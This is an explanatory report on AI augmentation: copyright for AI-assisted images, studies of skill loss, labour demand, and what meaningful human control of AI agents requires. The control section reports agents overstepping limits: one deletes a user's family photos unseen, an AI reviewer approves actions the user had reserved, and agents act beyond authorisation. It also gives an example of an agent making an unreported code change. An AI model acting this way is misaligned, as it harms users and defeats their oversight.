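Suppose ten writers working alone would produce ten stories with different plots, and readers would rate each story 6 out of 10. When the writers use an AI system, every story earns a 7, but six share a plot. Someone who reads only one story gets one rated a point higher, but someone who reads all ten encounters the same plot six times and will probably enjoy the sixth version less than its rating suggests.

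Each of these writers is augmented in the narrow sense, even if the collection is poorer, because that loss falls on readers and the culture rather than on the individual writer. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

This answer works less well when originality is part of the score. A story is original only compared with other stories, so it can become less original as other people publish similar ones. A rating that a writer earns as one of the first to use a system may not last once everyone uses it. The effect also depends on what the person wants from the work. Someone who writes a bedtime story for his son loses nothing if a stranger's child hears much the same one, and he is augmented in every sense he cares about. But a painter who wants above all to make pictures that nobody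 else would make is worse off if the tool pulls her towards the common style, however many "favourites" she collects.

### What the US Copyright Office requires

A rating doesn't measure how much of a picture the artist determined. Copyright depends on this, because the law gives rights to authors. US copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, shapes and colours of a work, but not ideas.

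The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies these principles to generative AI. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on what should qualify for copyright. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect protection. But copyright does not cover material if a person had too little control over its expressive elements, and with current, generally available technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control.

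The Office's reasons are practical. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* explains that image generators may add things the user did not ask for or leave out things she did. The same prompt can also produce different results. The Office also ran its own tests, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025). In one, it asked for a cat in a robe and glasses, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left the cat's breed, colouring and pose to the system, which also added a human hand holding the paper.

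Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works* lists other contributions that can count toward copyright: a person's own work that remains perceptible in the output, the creative selection or arrangement of material, and creative modifications. If an illustrator feeds in her own drawing of a mask and the generated picture still shows it, she has rights in what remains of her drawing. The U.S. Copyright Office also accepts that tools for editing regions of an image, unlike prompts alone, may let a person control where individual elements go, and it decides such cases one by one.

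The table shows how this has worked in practice, with a Chinese case for comparison.

| Work | Human contribution claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | None | Refused, and US courts agreed |
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Text, and arrangement of text and pictures | Protected, but not the individual pictures |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | The whole picture | Refused, lawsuit pending |
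| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Choice and arrangement of generated parts | Registered |
| Picture of a young woman, Beijing | Prompts, settings and choice of result | Protected |

#### Thaler and Allen

In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks running into a leafy portal. He named his AI system as the creator and claimed that it had worked independently. The Office refused, and PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) reports that he then lost in a district court in 2023 and an appeal court in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

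According to National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT*, the appeal court in Thaler's case expressly left open what happens when a person claims to be the author and to have used AI as a tool. Thaler could hardly have tested that question, since he had disclaimed any creative role.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests whether a person who directs an AI image generator is the author of its output. Allen sued the Copyright Office after it refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* as a whole. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and chose among the results, and that neither makes him the author of what Midjourney generated, however hard he worked. The Office accepts that his later edits added creative authorship, and says he could probably have registered the picture if he had agreed to exclude the generated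 image. It also says it has granted thousands of registrations for works made with AI.

By the same reasoning, the number of prompts hardly matters. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that somebody made with seven prompts. If prompts convey only ideas, Allen's 600 prompts give him no better claim to the generated image than seven would.

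According to *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026), both sides in Allen's case have asked the judge to decide it without a trial, and it was still pending in late 2026. The ruling may not settle whether a prompt can ever be enough for authorship. The judge must interpret the statute independently, but will mainly review whether the Office's refusal was reasonable on the evidence it had. The Office could win on that ground without the judge agreeing that no prompt can ever be enough.

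#### Selecting a picture and selecting its parts

*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is the US Copyright Office's clearest example of a generated picture that qualifies for copyright. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image software company Invoke, started with a generated image and replaced regions of it about 35 times, choosing among the results each time. The Office first refused to register the picture, but accepted it in January 2025 for the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI-generated material. According to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*, the Office found sufficient human authorship.

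Keirsey and Allen both selected from generated material, but their cases differ in what they selected. US law has long protected collections, such as an anthology whose editor holds no rights in the individual poems. Keirsey's picture is like an anthology because he decided which generated part went where, though the parts themselves remain unprotected. Allen mostly chose between complete pictures, which is more like choosing one book than compiling an anthology. This comparison slightly understates his role, because he kept changing the prompt in response to what he saw.

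Ashby would have been more impressed by Allen's method. Choosing one picture out of four takes two bits of selection. If Allen had made such a choice after each of 600 prompts, he would have supplied 1,200 bits, enough to single out one possibility among 2¹²⁰⁰, and the wording of the prompts would add more. A detailed digital picture takes up millions of bits, and Midjourney supplied nearly all of them. Allen's small share doesn't settle the question of authorship, because a photographer's choices also account for a tiny fraction of a photograph's data. The Office's test concerns which features of the picture a person determined, regardless of how many bits that took.

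#### The Beijing ruling

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger, Liu, then used it without his permission to illustrate a poem. Li had written a long list of what to include and avoid, adjusted the settings, and revised his instructions after seeing early results. The court held that these choices reflected his own intellectual effort and judgement, recognised him as the author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

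Li probably did less prompting than Allen. The Beijing court found that Li's instructions and settings shaped the expression, while the US Copyright Office treats instructions as ideas that the system then expresses. The Chinese ruling doesn't protect every generated picture. In a 2025 case, the same court rejected a claimant who couldn't produce records of how the picture was made.

German courts have also considered how much people contribute to AI-generated work. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, a Munich court denied copyright protection to some AI-generated images because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them. The court left open whether works could be protected when a person plays a substantial part in the creative process.

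### The commissioned artist and the camera

The Copyright Office compares a prompt to the instructions that a customer gives a commissioned artist. Set out in steps, the comparison is:

1. A customer who tells a portrait painter what she wants, even in detail, is not the author of the portrait, because the painter decides how to carry out her wishes.
2. A user's prompt also describes what she wants and leaves the image generator to determine how the picture will look.
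3. So she is not the author of the picture.
4. The generator is not a person, so it cannot be the author either.
5. So the picture has no author, and copyright does not protect it.

The first step holds for ordinary commissions. A customer who stands beside the painter and dictates the angle of every line is a harder case, because at some point she is using the painter's hand to make her own drawing. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* similarly objects that the Office doesn't fully explain why a user who writes very detailed prompts and extensively refines the output would still have too little influence over it.

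The Beijing court raised a different objection to the comparison. A commissioned painter has a will of her own and makes the choices that the customer left open, whereas a model has no will. The court therefore saw Li as a person using a tool, with no second creator to share the credit. This weakens the comparison but doesn't show that Li made the remaining choices, since nobody may have chosen a detail such as the shape of a cloud.

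Allen's main reply is that Midjourney is a tool, like a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in his portrait of Oscar Wilde, rejecting the argument that it was merely the mechanical work of a camera, because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen could add that copyright usually covers even a tourist's quick phone snapshot, though he was denied it for an image he generated with 600 prompts.

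The tourist's advantage isn't odd, because copyright in the United States doesn't reward effort. She points the camera, and the picture shows what was in front of it from where she stood. In a recent German case, a photographer's former business partner used AI to turn her underwater picture of a dog diving towards a red toy into a comic-style image. PetaPixel's *Dog Photographer Loses Copyright Case Over AI-Generated Comic Version of Her Image* (2026) reports that the court protected only choices a photographer controls, such as framing, perspective, lighting and sharpness. The new image changed all of these and kept the dog and the toy, which anyone may depict.

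A prompt that asks for a dog diving towards a red toy therefore supplies the part of the photograph that the German court left unprotected. The user can also ask for tight framing and a blurred background, and the generator may produce them. But a photographer sets the framing herself and sees it in the viewfinder, whereas a prompter requests it and waits to see whether the system produces it. The difference is one of degree, and it will shrink as generators follow instructions more reliably. The Office allows for this by limiting its conclusion to current technology.

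Chance-based art challenges the idea that an author must know what is coming. John Cage composed *Music of Changes* in 1951 by tossing coins, and Jackson Pollock could not have predicted every splash of paint. Both plainly authored their work. The US Copyright Office reasons that Pollock still chose the colours, built up the layers and moved his own arm, so unpredictability alone does not rule out authorship. Cage likewise composed the charts of sounds from which he chose by coin toss.

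On this view, Cohen has a strong claim to AARON's drawings because he wrote the rules that determined what it could draw, much as Cage wrote the charts. This holds even though Cohen could predict the drawings no better than Allen could predict Midjourney's images. Ridler's photographs give her a similar claim, at least where they remain visible in the result. Allen did not make Midjourney or choose what it learned from, so the comparison with Cage supports his claim much less.

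Allen can still argue that he made the picture his own by recognising it as the one he wanted. An American appeal court gave this idea some support in 1951, in a case about engravings of old paintings. It said that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might change the picture by accident and then adopt the change as his own. The Copyright Office replies that Allen cannot adopt expression he did not author. The engraver would have made the accidental mark by hand, whereas Allen first saw his picture when it appeared on the screen. A photographer who finds a bird she hadn't noticed in her shot is somewhere in between, and nobody disputes that the photograph is hers.

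## Effects on workers' skills and on demand for their work

Making a picture with an image generator may leave an artist better or worse at making the next one alone. Researchers can't tell which from the scores people earn while using an AI system, so they have tested programmers, school pupils, doctors and support staff with the system switched off. Employers also want to know how many people they still need, and a worker can become more capable but still find fewer jobs open to her.

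### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less from an unfamiliar task when AI helps them with it. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. None knew Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several operations at once. Shen and Tamkin randomly chose which participants could use an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

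Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, about a quarter lower than the others' average of 67 per cent. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the others about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so on average people who used AI learned less without saving much time.

The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions. PPC Land reports that participants without AI ran into three times as many errors while working as those with AI, including errors specific to Trio that the quiz later covered. The participants with AI may have missed practice that would have helped them on the quiz.

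Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the AI assistant, three of which preserved learning. Participants who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. Those who let it generate code and then checked that they understood the result had the highest average, 86 per cent.

These comparisons are much weaker than the main one. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have asked better questions. If half of the 52 had AI, each of the six patterns describes about four people on average. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show what they remembered a month later.

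### Pupils with hints or answers

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by deciding which kind of help each pupil got. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers divided nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey into three groups. One practised mathematics with GPT Base, a system built on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, also built on GPT-4, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

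The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and compare each group with the pupils who never had AI.

| Group | Practice with AI | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the harm avoided |

A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both versions were a great success. According to PsyPost, pupils who used GPT Base also misjudged how much they had learned, and they copied flawed answers they didn't understand.

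This is a reason to discount adults' own reports of how much they learn with AI. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 users of its model Claude, in which 68 per cent said they learned more with AI. Those who handed whole tasks to AI said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill.

GPT Tutor shows that AI help need not harm learning, but its design suits schools better than offices. Pupils do practice problems only to learn, so they lose nothing when the tool withholds the answer. A programmer who must fix a broken checkout page quickly wants the answer, and can usually switch to a tool that gives it.

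### Doctors who already had the skill

Pupils and junior engineers may fail to acquire a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether experienced people lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

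The data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before the change to 22.4 per cent after it, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95 per cent interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

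The study's main weakness is its comparison of two periods, because AI was not necessarily the only thing that changed between them. The patients may have been different, or the doctors busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the centres adopted AI. But patients' characteristics strongly affect these odds, which were 3.6 times as high for those aged 60 or over as for younger ones, and researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded. A group of similar centres that did not use AI over the same months would have shown how far detection fell anyway. According to Scimex, which carried the media release, the researchers stress these limits themselves.

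Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". A doctor used to the software marking suspicious spots may just search less hard when it is off, and might recover within days of being told about it. Other evidence points away from deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. The Polish figures justify a controlled study, but not the conclusion that AI makes doctors worse.

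### Support staff during outages

The best-known evidence that people can learn from an AI system at work comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support staff as their company gradually introduced a system that suggested replies to customers' messages. The system had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve the problem. Staff using it resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced staff resolved about 30 per cent more, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

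When the software failed and stopped making suggestions, staff who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived. The gain was larger among those who had used it for longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that staff had learned from the suggestions, because if they had only been copying, they should have returned to their old speed during an outage.

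The outages were a rough test of what staff could do without the system, and they support the claim that people can do more on their own after using it. The evidence is less clear than that from Shen and Tamkin's quiz, because speed is only part of good service and people also improve with months on the job. However, the gradual rollout let the researchers compare staff who had the system with staff still waiting for it.

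The support staff and the Turkish pupils both received ready-made answers, but in different circumstances. Someone who answers questions about the same product all day sees a good reply to each common problem many times and soon learns from the customer whether it worked, whereas a pupil who copies a wrong solution may not find out until the exam. This difference fits Berger and colleagues' tentative finding that explanations help only alongside feedback.

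### Is losing a skill harmless?

Some people would say that none of this matters much. Few adults can do long division quickly, and nobody proposes taking away their calculators. The argument is roughly this:

1. A practical skill is valuable because of what it lets a person get done.
2. With the tool, she can get the same things done at least as well.
3. The tool will be there whenever she needs it.
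4. So she loses nothing of value if the skill fades.

The argument still holds if its third step is slightly false. Taken at face value, the Polish figures mean that a doctor who has come to depend on AI finds adenomas in six fewer examinations per hundred when it is off than she did before she used it. If she finds them in three more per hundred when it is on, patients as a whole benefit as long as AI is on for more than two-thirds of examinations. A hospital where it fails one day a year would be far above that threshold. Programmers are less assured of access to AI, as the interruption to Claude Fable 5 showed, but they can often switch to another model.

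Bastani and colleagues point out that generative AI makes mistakes and that users must check its work. A shopkeeper can trust a calculator without knowing long division because it is practically never wrong, but a programmer needs debugging skill to notice that an agent has misread a requirement. Constant access to the agent doesn't replace that skill. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss of skill in debugging.

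The argument therefore holds for skills that the tool performs reliably, or whose results are easy to check by other means, but not for skills that people use to supervise the tool. It also doesn't account for people who value a skill for its own sake, such as a painter who likes to draw.

People may also become more skilled at using AI. In its March study of Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, after controlling for the task, model and country. The gain from practice could be smaller, because Claude judged whether conversations were successful and people who got poor results may have left before six months.

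### What economists mean by augmentation

Economists often use "augmentation" for technology that raises demand for human work, as opposed to technology that replaces it. This is separate from all four claims about what a person can do. To complicate matters, the theory of economic growth uses the word in a third way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, have dropped it for this reason and now write of "complementary" technology. In growth theory, a labour-augmenting technology multiplies the amount of work each person effectively does:

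output = F(capital, A × workers)

If A doubles, each worker does the work of two. An employer could respond by hiring more workers or by employing half as many.

Suppose that 100 people build 1,000 websites a year. AI then doubles what each of them can produce. Wages stay the same, labour is the only cost, and competition forces the price down by half. What happens to jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is e and stays constant, then

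websites sold = 1,000 × 2ᵉ

workers needed = 100 × 2ᵉ ÷ 2

| Elasticity | Websites sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 |

The technology is the same in every row. When elasticity is below 1, people lose jobs because customers don't want enough extra websites to keep everyone busy. When it is above 1, cheaper websites attract so many new customers that the industry has to recruit. If the companies faced no competition and kept the old price, they would still sell 1,000 websites but need only 50 people.

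Tax returns are probably near the top of the table, since a household needs only one a year however cheap they get. Software might be near the bottom, because many small organisations would like programs they can't afford. However, the extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted have not so far increased the total use of new apps, so demand may not keep up with supply.

### The Turing Trap and its critics

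Some economists think that inventors can influence which kind of technology the world gets. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that too many of them try to build machines that imitate people, as in Alan Turing's famous test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. A machine that does what a worker does is a substitute for her, so her employer won't pay her much more than the machine costs.
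2. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and political influence tends to go with it.
3. A machine that lets people do new things leaves them indispensable, so they can claim a share of the gains.
4. Researchers, businesses and governments nevertheless all have reasons to favour imitation. For example, US taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital.
5. Society therefore gets more automation than is good for it, and the people who lose out are too weak to change course.

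Brynjolfsson adds that imitation limits progress. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aircraft.

David Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. They compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that improve what an occupation produces from inventions that take over its tasks. New kinds of work appeared mainly where there were more inventions of the first sort, and demand for labour rose there. Inventions of the second sort reduced demand, and this effect has grown stronger over the last four decades, while the positive effect of the first sort has not. These findings are evidence for Brynjolfsson's distinction, but they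 don't establish that new work will appear quickly enough this time, or that those who lose the old jobs will be able to do the new ones.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating a task for some workers can augment others. London's taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. A navigation app automates that part of the job and makes their knowledge less valuable, but it also lets someone who drives well but has a poor memory earn a living by driving. Likewise, automated programming lets the retired nurse with the choir app carry out her plan. Similarly, among support staff, novices gained most from a system that passed on what the best of them knew.

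The objection weakens the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. An inventor can't choose to augment rather than automate if the same product augments one person's work and automates another's. Brynjolfsson can reply that the first two steps still hold for the experts, and that a job anybody can do rarely pays well. Autor and Thompson, as summarised by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, argue that an occupation may employ fewer people at higher pay when technology takes over its undemanding parts, but that pay may fall when technology takes over the expert parts. A novice who can enter an occupation because the skill no longer matters may therefore earn less than the experts used to.

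### How people use Claude

Since 2025 Anthropic has tried to measure the balance between automation and augmentation in its Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Claude. Each conversation falls into one of five types, or none. Two types count as automation. In *directive* conversations, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In *feedback loop* conversations, the user might ask for an email and then for a more casual version. The other three types, *task iteration*, *validation* and *learning*, count as augmentation.

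On Claude.ai, the chat service for the public, augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations in February 2026, up from 52 per cent the previous November, according to PPC Land. The main text of the June 2026 edition does not update this figure. Automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of that use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified rather than to more collaborative use.

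A split close to half and half between automation and augmentation does not show whether anyone's labour is in more or less demand, because the categories describe only the form of an exchange. A shopkeeper who has Claude translate her menu is automating by this definition, even if she would never have paid a translator. If a company dismisses four of its five editors and the remaining one refines texts with Claude, that editor's work counts as augmentation.

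Anthropic (2026) says in its January edition that it gets these measures by asking Claude questions about the transcripts, but a transcript doesn't show what the person did next. Someone who gives a one-line instruction may then spend an hour checking the result. Counting conversations also gives a request for a synonym the same weight as an afternoon of work by an agent.

That last problem is growing. Anthropic acknowledges in the June edition that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use its models, as long-running agents take over more of the work. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained a single human prompt. The 53 per cent figure therefore describes a product that accounts for a shrinking share of what Claude does.

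### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records measure demand for labour more directly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of the tasks involved a language model could help with or do. They find no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the group with the most such tasks.

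Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 jobs that young people held in the exposed groups, 89 remain, compared with 110 if those jobs had grown at the same rate as the others. This is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have been hiring fewer young people but have not been dismissing more of those they already employ.

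The researchers say that the 19 per cent is not an estimate of AI's effect. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Others have pointed to remote work, which may make young staff harder to train, and to disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, holding one other characteristic constant at a time.

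| Held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and may not apply to the rate rises of 2022. Controlling for education halves the gap, and the last two figures are not statistically significant by the usual standard. Interpreting them is a matter of judgement, because controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If graduates' jobs suffered for some other reason, the smaller figure is more accurate.

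The timing also fits more than one explanation. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after late 2022, which is consistent with the spread of AI but also with other changes since then.

A more serious doubt is whether the payroll figures represent the whole country, since they over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true gap could be zero. However, SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, says that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

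The best evidence that AI is involved comes from combining the payroll records with the Economic Index. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, and showed no clear relation to how much people used it to augment their work. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the weaknesses of the index also affect this result. For example, the index counts a request for a more casual email as automation. It seems likely that AI has reduced some hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but the effect could be anywhere from small to most of the gap.

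Employers' accounts fit this conclusion. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian article on the findings. Only two companies had eliminated a job outright, nine had cut back on contractors, and ten had hired people because of AI. The companies were all Anthropic customers and were not a random sample.

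*From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in the Financial Express, reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that managers there increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical expertise.

People have usually gained that judgement by doing junior work. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now and can recruit experienced people from its competitors later, but only if some competitor has trained them. Beginners who do get hired may find that AI now does the tasks they would have learned from. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews noticed this after AI began writing first drafts, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese summary. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts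 together, which takes some of the senior lawyers' time but restores some of the juniors' practice.

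## What human control requires

The lawyers who correct those drafts can change any sentence before a client sees it. Many other people who supervise an AI system have the same formal authority but can do much less with it. A programmer who may reject any pull request has less control over the code if she must review forty in a morning.

### Six parts of control

Control over an AI system's work requires at least the authority to decide, information, the competence to judge, time, the power to stop or undo the work, and freedom from pressure to approve it. A person can be formally in charge and still lack one or more of these.

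A person has real authority only if the system waits for their decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Even when the user had reserved the decision by setting Claude to "Needs approval", the product sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user. In one test, the reviewer approved the creation of an email draft this way.

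Second, human control requires information, because people can't veto an action they don't know about. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who had the agent Claude Cowork clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

Human control requires competence. Suppose the retired nurse with the choir app has an agent that asks permission to run a command, and the command would erase the record of who has borrowed which score. She can see the full command and is under no time pressure, but she can't tell it from a harmless one.

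A person may understand a system very well and still have too little time to control it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives the example of a nuclear reactor in which some failures develop within a few seconds. The operator may have the authority to shut it down, but needs more time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build it if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

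Someone may also see a mistake in time but be unable to correct it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), some agents that operate a web browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, give the user no way to take part in a task once it has started. If such an agent begins booking the wrong hotel, the user can't redirect it. Most agents let users stop them, but stopping an agent doesn't recover a non-refundable payment. In 2026 agents repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised.

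The last part of control is freedom from pressure. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has to write a page of reasons whenever she departs from the system's recommendation, but not when she follows it, and her manager receives a monthly count of her departures. She has the other five parts of control, but she will probably object only to the most glaring errors.

Some parts of human control can make up for others. A programmer can merge a new button colour after a glance because she can change it back tomorrow. Being able to undo the change means she can spend less time reviewing it first, but she can only undo a mistake if she finds out about it.

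### Tracking and tracing

A list of parts doesn't specify how much of each is enough, or whether one person must have them all. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a more general standard. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and scholars wanted people to keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Having a person "in the loop" was not enough if that person only pressed a button when a light came on.

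Their theory adapts an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people control an action in the relevant sense if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is their own. A man with agoraphobia who can't bring himself to go outside and help an injured stranger fails the first test. Somebody acting under the influence of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both tests to systems made up of people and machines:

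1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Both conditions are necessary. Tracking depends on what would happen if circumstances were different, so good results don't prove it. An image classifier may sort photographs of wolves and huskies perfectly because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, but it would misclassify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

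The programmer who merges the agent's fix for the free-delivery bug also merges a change to the voucher rule that the agent didn't mention. Suppose the agent copied the new rule from a pattern elsewhere in the code. If the shop's managers had wanted the opposite rule, the agent would have written the same code, the tests would have passed and the programmer would still have merged it. Nothing in the process responded to the managers' reasons or to the customers' claim to pay the advertised price, so the process fails the tracking condition even if the managers happen to like the rule.

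The agent did follow the programmer's immediate instruction, since orders of exactly £50 now qualify. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "proximal" tracking and distinguishes it from "distal" tracking, which concerns people's wider aims. It points out that an agent can be perfect at proximal tracking and still fail at distal tracking.

The process could pass without anyone reading the agent's code. A colleague's test based on the shop's delivery policy might be enough, or the team could bar the agent from the pricing files. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving separate lanes to self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

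The programmer meets the tracing condition if she can know that agents sometimes alter neighbouring rules, what a wrong rule would do to customers, and that people may blame her for merging it. She doesn't need to have understood this particular change. Philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. He chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a programmer who decides in the morning to merge whatever the agent produces, aware of the risk, still meets the tracing condition in the afternoon. But the process is under meaningful human control only if it also tracks the shop's reasons.

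Tracing fails when one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it, because the condition requires the same person to do both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In the shop, the programmer may know how agents go wrong but assume that the colleague who approves her change will answer for it. The colleague may accept this responsibility but believe that code that passes its tests has no such errors.

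The standard depends on whose reasons are relevant, which is itself a moral question. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what she wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses a stricter reading, which requires the system to respond to good reasons, not just to the reasons of the person in charge. There is also no general threshold for how reliably a system must respond. The two conditions are therefore more useful for showing that a team lacks control than for certifying that it has enough.

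### Levels of automation

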